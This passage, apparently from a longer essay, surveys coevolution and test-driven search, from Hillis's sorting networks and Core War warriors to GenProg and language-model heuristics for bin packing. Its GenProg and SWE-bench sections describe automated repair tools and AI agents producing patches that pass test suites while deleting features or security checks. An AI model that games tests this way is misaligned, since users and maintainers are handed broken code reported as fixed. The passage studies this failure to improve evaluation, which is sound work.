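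Small test groups also needed only about a million trials per generation, whereas running every network on every zero-one list would have taken about 4.3 billion. The full set of lists is then needed only to check the finished network.

| 16-item network | Steps |
|---|---|
| Bose and Nelson, 1962 | 65 |
| Batcher, and separately Floyd and Knuth, 1964 | 63 |
| Shapiro, 1969 | 62 |
| Green, 1969 | 60 |
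| Best evolved without evolving tests | 65 |
| Best evolved with evolving tests | 61 |

Searches with evolving tests did not tend to get stuck, even after tens of thousands of generations, and Hillis reports that they produced consistently better results sooner. But he doesn't say how many searches he ran. He also tried varying the tests over time and from place to place without evolving them, but gives no results for either. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from varying the tests rather than evolving them. Pagliuca and Nolfi's pole-balancing controllers improved a good deal when the researchers only replaced the starting positions at intervals.

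Evolving tests can cover only conditions that the test format can represent. Hillis's tests were lists of items, so no mutation could have introduced a higher temperature or a faulty component. The designer still has to decide which kinds of conditions can vary.

### Solutions that fit only their current opponents

A solution that evolves against particular tests may become good at those tests and little else. Bullock argued in 1995 that the way to prevent this is to evolve solutions against many kinds of test at once. He took the idea from biology, where Daniel Janzen distinguished "true" coevolution from "diffuse" coevolution.

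In true coevolution, a specific trait in one population and a specific trait in another keep changing in response to each other. One example is the egg patterns of birds that lay in other species' nests and the hosts' ability to recognise foreign eggs. In diffuse coevolution, a trait responds to a whole group of traits, often in several species. For example, many crustaceans have hard, ridged shells because their predators had various ways to pierce or crush them.

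Bullock connects this with two ways of life. A parasite usually lives on one host species, often outnumbers it and can breed just as fast, so it can meet each new defence with a specific change of its own. A predator hunts many kinds of prey and mostly meets general defences such as hiding and alertness, so it needs general abilities. He calls evolved solutions parasite-like if they fit one narrow challenge and predator-like if they can cope with change. (Hillis used the word "parasites" for his tests, but Bullock is classifying solutions.)

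The distinction matters to an engineer because a parasite must keep evolving to succeed. A population of parasite-like solutions may keep up with changing tests indefinitely, but a solution stops evolving once someone takes it out of the population to use it. It will then probably fail when conditions change, as Clever Hans did when he couldn't see his trainer.

Bullock therefore advises against setups in which the solutions outnumber the tests, evolve faster than the tests and face simple pressure. He considers Hillis's experiment a good model because the two populations evolved at similar rates and the networks faced many different test groups over time. This interpretation is reasonable, but Hillis never compared varied tests with uniform ones, and Bullock ran no experiment. Bullock also says that coevolution may be unnecessary where a designer can write a good fixed fitness function.

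### Tests that become too hard

If all candidates fail every test, or all pass every test, they have the same score and selection cannot favor any of them. Cartlidge and Bullock (2002), in *Learning lessons from the common cold*, call this disengagement and produced it deliberately in a simple game.

Each solution was a string of 100 bits, and each test was a pair of such strings. A solution's strength was its number of ones. A test's strength was the number of positions where at least one of its two strings had a one, which gave tests an advantage. When a solution met a test, the stronger one won. Both populations started with all zeros, and mutation alone would take solutions to a strength of about 50 and tests to about 75.

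When tests earned points for every win, both populations improved quickly at first. In a typical run, they disengaged at about generation 75, because every test could beat every solution. Both populations then drifted back towards 50 and 75 and stayed disengaged until about generation 450. When Cartlidge and Bullock gave the tests three strings each, the tests pulled ahead at once and the solutions never caught up.

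They addressed this by giving the highest score to a test that solutions beat in a quarter of their contests, and a lower score to a test that won every time. With this rule, the populations stayed engaged in every run with three-string tests, and both became stronger than under the original rule. The two researchers also coevolved sorting networks in the same paper, and they say the results suggest that milder tests can help there too.

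Panait and Luke found signs of the same problem when they compared six ways of choosing tests:

- keeping one random set throughout
- drawing a new random set every generation
- drawing a new random set for every candidate
- fitness sharing, which draws a new set every generation and gives more weight to tests that most of the population fails
- coevolving sets of tests with the programs
- coevolving single tests, with fitness sharing

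Each method ran 50 times on each of four standard problems, and the best program from each run was then judged on a separate set of tests. The top group in the table contains the methods that did best in the statistical comparisons.

| Problem | Tests used in each evaluation | Top group | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the formula x⁴ + x³ + x² + x from sample points | 20 of infinitely many | Coevolution, new set each generation, fitness sharing | Coevolution with sharing |
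| Use three address bits to select one of eight data bits | 16 of 2,048 | New set for each candidate, fitness sharing | Coevolution |
| Guide a simulated ant along a broken food trail from any start | 10 of 4,096 | Coevolution, coevolution with sharing | Fixed set |
| Report whether four bits contain an even number of ones | 8 of 16 | Coevolution with sharing, fitness sharing | Coevolution |

Plain coevolution was in the top group on two problems and came last on the other two. No method was best on every problem, and the fixed set never reached the top group.

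Panait and Luke suggest that the difference depends on how easily a test can become harder. In the two problems with yes-or-no inputs, flipping a bit or two can turn an easy test into one that most programs fail, so the tests may have become harder too fast for the programs to keep up. With the formula and the ant, a small change to a test usually changes the result only slightly.

To check this, they slowed the tests' evolution on the four-bit problem by cutting the number of test sets from 128 to two and making mutations ten times rarer. The resulting programs were significantly better. This supports their explanation, though it was a quick check on one problem.

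Their version of coevolution was also much narrower than Hillis's. All the programs in a generation faced the same set of tests, which had done best against the previous generation's best program. This is close to the one-on-one pressure that Bullock warned about, yet it worked well on two of the problems. Hillis had thousands of test groups evolving in different places, so the poor results on the other two problems don't show that his method would have failed on them.

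### Cycles and the use of an archive

Coevolving populations can also cycle through the same solutions. Suppose network A fails only on list X, and network B fails only on list Y. If A is common, X spreads, so B replaces A. Then Y spreads and X dies out, because B can sort it. With X gone, A returns. Both populations keep changing, and each new winner beats its opponents, but the networks never get better.

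Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, show oscillations in simple number games where players beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors. They distinguish a player's performance against its current opponents from its performance on an outside measure. Coevolutionary search selects players only by how they do against current opponents, so a researcher needs the outside measure to tell progress from cycling. For sorting networks, performance on the full set of zero-one lists can serve as that measure.

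A common remedy is to keep an archive of past tests and score every new candidate on them as well. If X stays in the archive after it has died out of the population, A can't get a perfect score again when Y spreads. A third network that sorts both lists will beat A and B. However, every evaluation takes longer as the archive grows.

### Core War

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such an archive on programs that fight each other. It used Core War, a game from 1984 in which small programs called warriors share the memory of a simulated computer. The computer runs one instruction from each warrior in turn. Warriors can overwrite one another's code, and the last one running wins.

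A warrior's score depended on how long it survived and how few others survived with it. In a battle between two, for instance, a warrior whose opponent crashed halfway through would score 1.5 and the opponent 0.5. The evaluator averaged the scores over 20 battles with random starting positions in memory. The search used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to rewrite existing warriors instead of flipping bits at random.

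Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written warriors. For 96.3 per cent of the human warriors, at least one evolved warrior could win or tie. But an individual evolved warrior could beat or tie only 27.9 per cent of them on average. The researchers conclude that the evolved warriors were brittle and had probably overfitted to their training opponents.

They then ran 96 searches, each starting from a different human warrior and lasting for many rounds. Every round evolved a new warrior against the winners of previous rounds, so each solution became a test for its successors. In some searches a new warrior faced only the latest winner, and in others up to ten past winners.

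To measure generality, the researchers pitted each evolved warrior one-on-one against 317 human warriors and calculated the share it beat or tied. The test was entirely or almost entirely held out, since each search had trained against at most one human warrior. Average generality rose over the rounds.

The archive reduced cycling. Kumar and colleagues counted every group of three warriors in which the first beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first. They found 77 per cent fewer such groups when new warriors faced up to ten past winners than when they faced only the latest one.

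The archive's contribution to generality is less clear, because generality also rose in searches where warriors faced only the latest winner. Even those searches drew on earlier rounds, since each round began with all the earlier winners as possible starting points for new warriors. A long archive also changes slowly, because each new opponent is a smaller share of it.

Warriors from different searches became more alike in behavior, but not in code. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the searches were approaching one general-purpose strategy. But the trend was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs.

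Gabor (2021) applies a similar idea outside games in *Self-Adaptive Fitness in Evolutionary Processes*. An evolutionary algorithm searches for hard test scenarios while a reinforcement-learning agent trains on them. Researchers can also search for adversarial instances to test packing and routing heuristics.

Kumar and colleagues chose one of the evolved Core War warriors as an example of strong performance. It beat 254 of the 317 human warriors, tied with 14 and lost to 49.

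## Software patches that pass the tests and break the program

An ordinary program has no set of tests that can prove it correct, as the 65,519 lists can for a sorting network. Its developers instead write a test suite, which pairs inputs with their expected outputs, and rerun it whenever they change the code. GenProg, which Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (2009), repairs bugs by evolutionary search and uses a test suite as its fitness function.

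The project later won a prize for repairing 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. The prize notice, SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014), gives the average cost of a successful repair as $7.32. But when another team examined the patches in 2015, it found correct patches for only two of the 105 bugs.

### How GenProg repairs a program

GenProg starts with a program's source code, at least one failing test that shows the bug, and several passing tests for behaviour worth keeping. As Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *GenProg* (2012), each candidate is an altered copy of the program. A mutation deletes a statement, inserts a copy of another statement after it, or swaps two statements. Inserted statements come only from the same program, on the assumption that a programmer who forgot a check in one place probably remembered it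 in another.

To narrow the search, GenProg records which statements run during each test and gives them weights. A statement with a higher weight is more likely to be mutated. Statements that run only in the failing test have a weight of 1, and those that also run in a passing test have a weight of 0.01 or 0. GenProg never changes statements that the failing test doesn't run. It also recombines pairs of candidates.

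The fitness function used in the 2012 experiments was:

fitness = (originally passing tests that the candidate passes) + 10 × (originally failing tests that it passes)

A candidate that does not compile scores zero. GenProg stops searching when a candidate passes every test, then discards any edits that are unnecessary for passing. On 16 programs, an average of 77 per cent of trials produced a repair.

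Le Goues and colleagues knew that a search could pass the failing test by breaking the program. Their example is a web server that crashes on a malicious request. A version that ignores all requests avoids this crash, so the test suite also needs a test that fetches an ordinary page.

### Deleting a feature to pass a test

A small invented example shows how this can happen even with several passing tests. An online shop uses these lines to work out what a customer owes:

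```
total = sum of the prices
if the order has a coupon:
    total = total - 10
return total
```

The bug is that expired coupons still work. The developers have four tests, and the program passes three of them. They never tested the case in the last row of the table.

| Order | Coupon | Right answer | Original program | Discount line deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | None | £30 | £30 | £30 |
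| £50 | None | £50 | £50 | £50 |
| £80 | None | £80 | £80 | £80 |
| £30 | Expired | £30 | £20 | £30 |
| £30 (untested) | Valid | £20 | £20 | £30 |

The original program has a fitness of 3. Deleting the discount line raises the fitness to 13, the maximum, but stops every coupon from working. A correct patch, which would check the coupon's date, also scores 13.

GenProg is much more likely to find the deletion than the correct patch, because the deletion takes one mutation and the correct patch needs a date check that GenProg can copy from elsewhere in the program. The discount line also has the highest weight, because it is the only statement that runs in the failing test and in no passing test. GenProg's method of locating faulty code therefore also leads it to code that no passing test protects. One test with a valid coupon would have ruled out the deletion.

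### Checking the reported patches

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined the published patches of GenProg and two related tools: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which searches in a fixed order.

Of GenProg's 414 patches, 304 did not pass the tests but were accepted because of faults in the evaluator. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error, and ignored its output. For the programming language php, the script that ran each test was written in php and ran on the patched version, so a bad patch could crash the script in a way that the evaluator counted as a pass.

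Qi and colleagues called the other 110 patches plausible but judged that only five of them fixed their bugs. For every plausible but wrong patch, they had a test that exposed the fault and that the developers' own version of the program passed.

They also built a tool called Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes code, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. The table counts the bugs for which each tool had at least one patch of each kind:

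| Tool | Bugs attempted | Reported as repaired | Plausible patch | Correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

Kali did at least as well as the other tools because they were mostly removing functionality too. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one piece of code or adding one early exit. Often, as in the coupon example, the failing test was the only one that used the removed feature. One bug in libtiff was a faulty check against integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which reopened a security hole that let attackers run their own code. Other patches stopped programs from doing routine jobs such as decompressing files.

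Qi and colleagues then repaired the evaluator, added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added tests for those too, it produced none, so the stronger tests had blocked wrong patches without helping GenProg find correct ones.

One possible reason is that GenProg could not build the right patches from existing statements. A later tool that allowed more kinds of changes could express correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but GenProg could express only three of those patches. The fitness function may also have given the search too little guidance. Most of the bugs had a single failing test, so a partial repair scored no better than the original program. By contrast, the score used to evolve Thompson's circuit rewarded very small improvements.

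The results come from one set of bugs, but GenProg's creators chose that set. Qi and colleagues note that deletions would probably succeed less often if the tests covered the faulty features more thoroughly. They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to a program's behavior, which it may have been unreasonable to expect from a tool that only rearranges existing code.

### A second test suite

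For *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues, including Le Goues, one of GenProg's creators, collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each assignment had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, and a tool called KLEE generated most of the other from the instructor's model solution. GenProg used one suite to make its repairs, and the researchers held out the other to judge the repairs.

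With the instructor's tests, GenProg found a patch for about 60 per cent of the faulty programs. The median patch passed every test used in the repair but only 75 per cent of the held-out tests, and the mean for held-out tests was 68.7 per cent. Patches were better when GenProg used more of the instructor's tests. They were much worse when it used the generated suite and the researchers checked the patches against the instructor's tests.

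For example, a student's function for finding the median of three numbers gave no answer when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg used the six generated tests to repair it. One of its patches in effect returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one of the six tests had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test, which used 2, 0 and 1, the third number was the median.

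On the instructor's seven tests, this patch fixed the only case the student's program had failed, 8, 2, 6, but broke two that had worked. It returned 8 for the input 6, 2, 8 and 2 for the input 8, 6, 2.

Another GenProg run, with the same tests but a different random seed, made the function return the third number only when it had ruled out the other two. That patch is correct for any three numbers. Both patches had perfect scores, so chance alone determined which one a run found.

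### What the method's defenders reply

Le Goues and colleagues had already defended some patches that remove functionality. One of their repairs stopped php from replacing single characters in text, because an attacker could use that function to run malicious code. They argue that disabling a function is often a legitimate response to a security hole, but accept that it could do harm elsewhere. Another repair limited a directory server to 127 types of data tag, but the server used only about 30. Whether such a patch is a failure depends on what the program's users need, as with Bullock's bridge. For two of the bugs that Kali fixed correctly, the developers' patch also just deleted a condition.

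A second reply is that people overfit too, writing solutions that pass the given tests but fail others. Smith and colleagues ran the students' final programs on the held-out tests, and many of the programs also failed some of them. They found no statistically significant difference between the students' patches and GenProg's. The comparison is fair in that the students also had feedback from the instructor's tests, but they were beginners. In Qi and colleagues' study, the professional developers' versions passed the new tests that GenProg's patches failed.

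Others see automatic patches as suggestions for a person to check. Le Goues, Holtschulte and colleagues note in *The ManyBugs and IntroClass Benchmarks for Automated Repair of C Programs* that software companies already pay outsiders for possible repairs and reject most of them after review. Even a wrong patch can help a developer find a bug, and Kali's patches often changed the same line or function as the developers' eventual repair. But this approach depends on reviewers noticing what is missing. Qi and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers answered questions about maintaining GenProg's patches, and Qi's team found no sign that any of those developers had noticed errors.

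Repair tools other than GenProg share this weakness, including some that don't use evolution. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) describes it as common among tools that measure correctness by tests. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) covers several tools for Java, including one that works backwards from the tests to a condition that satisfies them. The researchers examined 84 patches by hand and concluded that the tools could correctly fix nine bugs.

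### Preferring smaller changes

A small patch seems less likely to contain special handling for particular tests, and it is easier for a person to check. GenProg therefore reduces each patch to the edits needed to pass the tests. Smith and colleagues compared patches before and after this step and found no significant difference in how many held-out tests the patches passed.

The coupon example suggests why. Deleting the discount is about as small as a change can be, while the correct patch has to add code. Reducing a patch can also do harm, because GenProg keeps only the edits that affect a test result. If a candidate patch included an edit that preserved valid coupons, GenProg would remove that edit as unnecessary.

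Combining several patches didn't help much either. Smith and colleagues ran up to 20 patches for the same bug and used the most common output. For GenProg, this did no better than a single patch. If most of the patches delete the same feature, the most common output will reflect that deletion too.

### Generated tests and the source of right answers

Software can easily generate thousands of extra test inputs, but each one also needs a correct output to compare against. Researchers call a source of correct outputs an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem.

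One option is to run the original program on each new input and treat its output as correct. In the coupon example, the program would correctly charge £30 for a generated order of £40 with a valid coupon, and the patch that deletes the discount would fail the test. But because of the bug, the program would also charge £30 for a £40 order with an expired coupon, so the correct patch would fail that test. The two outputs alone don't show which one is correct.

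In *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, Yu and Danglot (2018) found that generated tests helped to stop a repair tool called Nopol from breaking working behaviour with its patches. The tests did very little for incomplete repairs, which fix the bug for the tested input but not for others. An earlier study, *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), gave generated tests to Nopol and to a Java version of GenProg. The tools produced different patches, but hardly any additional correct ones.

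Some failures can be detected without knowing what a particular program should output, because hardly any program should crash or corrupt its own memory. Yang (2017) describes a tool called Opad that generates inputs and rejects patches that cause such faults. It filtered out 321 (75 per cent) of 427 overfitted patches from GenProg and other tools, which fits the finding that many bad patches delete safety checks. Opad would miss the deleted discount, because a program that charges £30 instead of £20 can do so without crashing or corrupting memory.

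In the student experiment, the right answers came from the instructor's model solution. That works well for research, but a developer who already had a correct version of the program would not need to repair it. In practice, someone usually has to say what the program should do, either case by case or by giving a general rule such as "an expired coupon never changes the total".

### Patches written by language-model agents

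Most repair tools today are agents built on language models. An agent reads a bug report, looks through the code, edits it and runs it to check the result. Most of these patches are not evolved, since no population of candidates competes over many generations. But benchmarks still use tests to decide which patches are correct, so, as with evolved patches, they can accept one that breaks something the tests don't cover.

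The best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, uses real bug reports from open-source Python projects and checks each patch with tests the developers wrote for their own fix. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (*UTBoost*, 2025) used a language model to write more tests, with the developers' fix as the reference for correct behaviour. They found 36 problems whose tests were inadequate and 345 patches the benchmark had wrongly counted as passing. Correcting these errors changed the scores of 24.4 per cent of the entries on the leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that people had screened for quality.

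In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) found that 7.8 per cent of the patches the benchmark counted as correct failed the project's full set of developer-written tests, and that 29.6 per cent behaved differently from the developers' fix on some input. A difference is not always an error, since a bug report may allow more than one solution. When the researchers inspected such patches by hand, they judged a little over a quarter certainly wrong.

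These agents do far better than GenProg, which correctly patched only two of 105 bugs, though the benchmarks differ too much for an exact comparison. One likely reason is that language models learn from a great deal of human code and can write new statements. Qi and colleagues had already reported that a tool that learned from human patches correctly fixed 14 of the same 105 bugs.

Software maintainers judge patches by more than whether they pass tests. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers to review AI-written patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. It reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that they would have rejected about half, even after allowing for inconsistency in their decisions. This doesn't mean that half the patches were faulty, because maintainers also reject patches for poor style, and the agents couldn't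 respond to comments as a human contributor would. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Tests that reject correct patches

Test suites can also reject correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about one in six of the benchmark's 500 problems. The share among the other 362 is probably lower, because OpenAI had picked the ones where models kept failing. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and concluded that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of coding ability.

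A test might reject a correct patch by checking for a detail that the bug report never mentioned. Suppose the shop's developers fixed the coupon bug and also made the program display "Coupon expired". If their new test looks for those exact words, it will reject a patch that charges the right amount but displays "This coupon is no longer valid".

In an evolutionary search, an incorrect test like this would do more damage than a missing one. If no test covers valid coupons, a correct patch and a harmful one score the same, so the search may find either. An incorrect test gives the correct patch a lower score, so selection works against it.

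## Packing and routing heuristics evolved with language models

Since 2023, many researchers have used language models in place of random mutation, as in the Core War experiment. A language model can write new statements, while GenProg could only rearrange those already in a program. These researchers often evolve heuristics, quick rules that give good but rarely perfect solutions to problems such as packing, routing and scheduling.

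The best-known evolved heuristics are rules for packing items into bins. They beat the standard rules on problems like those used to evolve them. But in 2025 an independent team tested five of them on a wide range of other problems, and a standard rule did better overall than any of the five. Later methods have narrowed this gap, mostly by evolving the heuristics on different problems.

### How FunSearch evolves a packing rule

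This line of work began with FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues presented in *Nature* in December 2023. One of their test cases was online bin packing, in which items of various sizes arrive one at a time and each must go into a bin before the next appears. All bins have the same capacity, and the aim is to use as few as possible.

A packing rule can take the form of a short function that scores every bin, based on the size of the item and the space left in the bin. The item goes into the bin with the highest score. FunSearch evolves this function and leaves the rest of the program alone:

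1. The software picks some of the best functions found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model writes a new function based on them.
3. The evaluator uses the new function to pack a set of sample problems and scores it by the number of bins.
4. Good functions join the population and can appear in later prompts.

The language model does not change during the search. *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) reports that FunSearch needs millions of queries to the model and days of computing to produce a heuristic for one set of problems.

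### A good rule outside its range

One FunSearch rule evolved on 20 problems, each with 120 items. The item sizes were whole numbers from 20 to 100, all equally likely, and each bin held 150. The rule is a list of eleven if-then statements, but Herrmann and Pallez show that it amounts to roughly this:

1. If the item would leave 7 units or less in some bin, use the bin where it would leave the least.
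2. Otherwise, use the first bin where it would leave more than 21 units.

An empty bin always meets the second condition, so the rule opens a new bin rather than leave a gap of 8 to 21 units. This makes sense when no item is smaller than 20, because such a gap would nearly always stay empty.

The standard rule for comparison is Best Fit, which puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. On a short list of sizes within the range, the evolved rule saves a bin:

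| Item | Best Fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | Bin 1, 70 left | Bin 1, 70 left |
| 55 | Bin 1, 15 left | Bin 2, 95 left |
| 70 | Bin 2, 80 left | Bin 1, full |
| 95 | Bin 3, 55 left | Bin 2, full |

The next list includes two items of size 15, just below the range:

| Item | Best Fit | Evolved rule |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | Bin 1, 80 left | Bin 1, 80 left |
| 65 | Bin 1, 15 left | Bin 2, 85 left |
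| 15 | Bin 1, full | Bin 1, 65 left |
| 70 | Bin 2, 80 left | Bin 3, 80 left |
| 65 | Bin 2, 15 left | Bin 1, full |
| 15 | Bin 2, full | Bin 2, 70 left |

Best Fit now needs two bins and the evolved rule needs three, because a gap of 15 is large enough to be useful. The evolved rule can also do worse on a longer list. If 600 items of size 10 arrive, it puts only 12 in each bin and uses 50 bins, while Best Fit puts 15 in each and uses 40.

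These lists are hand-picked to show the effect. On 1,000 random lists of 500 items from the original range, Herrmann and Pallez measured an average saving of 2.0 per cent over Best Fit. On lists of fewer than 90 items, Best Fit did better on average, even though the item sizes were still in that range. The evolved rule opens bins early and needs enough later items to fill them, so its performance also depends on the length of the list.

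### Five evolved rules on 6,064 problems

FunSearch's creators tested their rules on new problems, but the item sizes came from the same distributions as in training. *Beyond the Hype* (Sim, Renau and Hart, 2025) reports a much broader test by three researchers from Edinburgh Napier University who had not developed any of the evolved rules.

They tested three rules from FunSearch and two from a 2024 project called Evolution of Heuristics (EoH). EoH's main method evolves a plain-English description of each heuristic alongside its code, while a variant, EoC, evolves only the code. Two of the FunSearch rules, FS1 (the if-then rule above) and FS2, had evolved on sizes from 20 to 100. The third, FSW, and both EoH rules had evolved on sizes from a Weibull distribution, which is bell-shaped here and resembles the sizes in many real scheduling problems.

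The competition was five simple rules that people had designed by the early 1970s:

- Best Fit uses the fullest bin with room for the item.
- First Fit uses the earliest-opened bin with room.
- Worst Fit uses the emptiest bin.
- Almost Worst Fit tries the second emptiest bin first.
- Next Fit keeps only one bin open and closes it when an item doesn't fit.

The test problems came from 12 datasets, 11 of them from a public library. Bin capacities ranged from 50 to 1.5 million, and the longest lists had a million items. Many of the datasets were meant for packing with all the items known in advance, so Sim and colleagues shuffled the items. They measured how far each rule's bin count exceeded, in percent, a theoretical minimum, which is the total size of the items divided by the bin capacity.

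Best Fit came first overall and was best, or joint best, on 10 of the 12 datasets. The evolved rules varied widely:

| Evolved rule | Evolved on | Result on the 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| FS1 | Sizes 20 to 100 | Second overall, close to Best Fit on most datasets |
| FS2 | Sizes 20 to 100 | Best on one dataset, but in the bottom half overall |
| EoC | Weibull sizes | Fourth overall, and best on the one Weibull dataset |
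| EoH | Weibull sizes | Never best or worst on a dataset |
| FSW | Weibull sizes | Worst on all 12 |

FSW used 113 per cent more bins than the minimum on average, compared with 5.85 per cent for Best Fit. But on problems with 10,000 items from the distribution FSW evolved on, it used 0.37 per cent more than the minimum, compared with 4 per cent for Best Fit. A company whose items followed that distribution would be right to choose FSW.

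FS1 may have held up because its thresholds are fixed. Gaps of 7 or 21 units are tiny in a bin that holds 10,000, so the rule will seldom reject a bin and will behave much like First Fit with a preference for very tight fits.

Sim and colleagues also tested whether better constants would improve the evolved rules, using a standard tuning program and new problems from the original distributions. Tuning changed the average result across the 12 datasets by between −2.5 and +0.9 per cent, so the choice of constants for those distributions was not the main weakness.

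In a further experiment, they kept item sizes between 20 and 100 and evolved the order of the items in each list until one rule beat all the others. They found 100 winning lists for every rule except Next Fit, which never won outright. They then tried each rule on the 800 lists that the other rules had won. FS2 came within 1 per cent of the winner on 28 per cent of these lists, compared with 12 per cent for Best Fit. FS2 could therefore handle unfamiliar orders of familiar sizes, though it did much worse when the sizes came from other distributions.

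### Two thresholds instead of an evolved program

Herrmann and Pallez, who are also independent of FunSearch, replaced its rules with one that has two adjustable thresholds, *a* and *b*. An item goes into the best-fitting bin if that would leave no more than *a* units of free space. Otherwise it goes into a bin where it would leave at least *b* units, or into a new bin if no such bin exists.

They chose a and b separately for each distribution by trying many combinations. For sizes from 20 to 100, the best values were 5 and 24, and the resulting rule used 0.71 per cent fewer bins than FunSearch's. For the Weibull problems, the best values were 1 and 21, and the rule beat FSW by 0.12 per cent and EoH by 0.15 per cent. All their experiments ran on a laptop in a few minutes, whereas Sim and colleagues cite an estimated cost of $800 to $1,400 for one FunSearch run.

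Herrmann and Pallez acknowledge that, with fixed thresholds, the new rule is as specialised as the evolved ones. But an engineer can see why it works and adjust it when the items change. This is harder with FSW, which subtracts from each bin's score the score of the bin before it in the list. Herrmann and Pallez could work out what it did only by watching it pack. It avoids leaving gaps below about 20 units, but that number appears nowhere in its code.

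They also concede that they had an advantage, because FunSearch had already shown that rules better than Best Fit existed for these problems.

### Evolving a set of ten heuristics

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *EoH-S*, evolved sets of ten heuristics that compensate for one another's weaknesses, instead of looking for one that suits every problem. Several of them had also developed EoH.

A set's score on a problem is the score of its best member on that problem. If f(h,i) is the waste when heuristic h solves problem i, the score of a set H over m problems is:

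F(H) = (1/m) × (sum over the m problems of the smallest f(h,i) for any h in H)

Suppose three heuristics waste these amounts on two problems:

| Heuristic | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| C | 9% | 1% | 5% |

A search for a single heuristic keeps B, but a search for a pair should keep A and C, whose best results average 1.5 per cent. Finding the best set is slow when there are many candidates, so EoH-S builds a set greedily, starting with B and then adding whichever heuristic improves the set most, which here is C. That pair averages 2.5 per cent, so the greedy method can miss the best set, although Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much worse its set can be.

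The set of heuristics was evolved on 128 Weibull packing problems with 200 to 2,000 items and a bin capacity of 100, then tested with up to 10,000 items and capacities of 200 and 500. It was best in five of six tests and tied in the other. With 5,000 items and a capacity of 200, it wasted 0.33 per cent, compared with 1.61 per cent for Best Fit and 1.25 per cent for the ten best heuristics from ReEvo, another method based on a language model.

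These figures overstate how well the set would do in online packing, because they use the best of ten results for each problem, picked after all ten heuristics have run. A real packer has to commit to one rule before seeing the items. The evaluation makes more sense for the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, because a planner can run all ten heuristics and keep the shortest trip. EoH-S's trips were 4 to 11 per cent longer than those of a strong standard solver, depending on the number of cities. This excess was 27 to 49 per cent smaller than with the next-best set of ten, though the figure given in the paper's text is 50 to 60 per cent.

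The gains in packing were smaller on public benchmarks that were less like the training problems. The ten heuristics improved on the best rival set by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on four of five datasets, while on the fifth they reduced waste from 13.8 to 9.5 per cent.

In the same experiments, a change in bin capacity was enough to make a specialised rule fail. On 1,000 items, FunSearch's published Weibull rule wasted 8.3 per cent with a bin capacity of 200 and 61.7 per cent with a capacity of 500, while Best Fit wasted 2.2 and 1.2 per cent. When Liu and colleagues ran FunSearch again on their 128 varied problems, the new rules wasted 2.1 and 1.2 per cent. The varied problems seem to have prevented this failure, but they also left FunSearch with little advantage over Best Fit. The new runs used a different language model and far fewer queries, which may also have limited the rules.

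### Searching for hard problems near the training ones

EoH-S must start with a varied set of training problems. *RAISE* (Liu, Figalli and colleagues, 2026) starts with only five and uses a second search to find harder ones. This is a form of coevolution that limits how far the new problems can differ from the originals.

RAISE evolves heuristics with a language model for five generations, then looks for a problem on which the current best heuristic does badly. It describes each candidate problem with 18 numbers. Nine control the mix of basic item-size patterns, such as mostly small, mostly large or two-peaked, and the other nine set the details. An ordinary evolutionary search adjusts these numbers without using the language model. RAISE then adds the hardest problem it found to the test set and scores every heuristic again.

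The distance between two problems is the average absolute difference between the numbers that describe their size distributions. If a candidate problem is more than ε from the nearest training problem, the software moves it back to a distance of ε. For example, if ε is 0.002 and the distance is 0.01, the software keeps a fifth of the difference between the two problems.

The stated goal is to find the heuristic with the best worst-case score within this limit, but the search selects on the mean score. Liu and colleagues explain that selecting on the minimum can be unstable, because a single unusual problem can decide which heuristics survive. Suppose heuristic A wastes 2 per cent on five problems and 9 per cent on a sixth, while B wastes 5 per cent on the five and 8.9 per cent on the sixth. Worst-case selection keeps B because it wastes 0.1 percentage points less on the sixth problem. Selection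 on the mean keeps A, which wastes 3.2 per cent on average, compared with 5.7 per cent for B. A ranking based on the worst score could also change completely when the search adds a new hard problem.

RAISE takes the mean of results across its test set, so good results on easy problems can offset a failure on a hard one. It relies on the growing number of hard problems in the set to give such failures more weight in the mean.

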